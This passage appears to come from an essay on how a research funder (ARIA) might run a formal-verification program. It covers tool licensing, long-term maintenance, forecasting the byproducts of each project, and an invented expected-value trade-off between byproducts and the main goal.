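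Ammann's plan licenses tools openly by default, which makes it easier for others to reuse the results. Somebody also has to maintain the tools. The early verifier Gypsy fell out of use after the NSA stopped supporting it. Ammann lists maintenance after 2027 among the questions ARIA has not yet answered. Reserving some of the budget for maintenance now would be a cheap precaution.

Hoare's test of benefit despite failure would be stricter if each project named at the start its expected byproducts, who would use them, and when someone else would probably have built them anyway. ARIA could then compare these forecasts with what companies and other researchers had achieved by the end of the program. The record would also include projects that left no byproducts, which are mostly missing from the early history of program verification.

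These measures make the main goal less likely to be reached if they divert people from it. In the invented example, a change that lowers the chance of success from 5% to 4% removes 10 units of expected value, so the byproducts must be worth about 10 units more to make up for it. A supporter who thinks the full guarantee is achievable may reject that trade. A critic who puts the chance close to zero would see almost nothing to lose, and would want the money to go directly to whichever tools are worth having.
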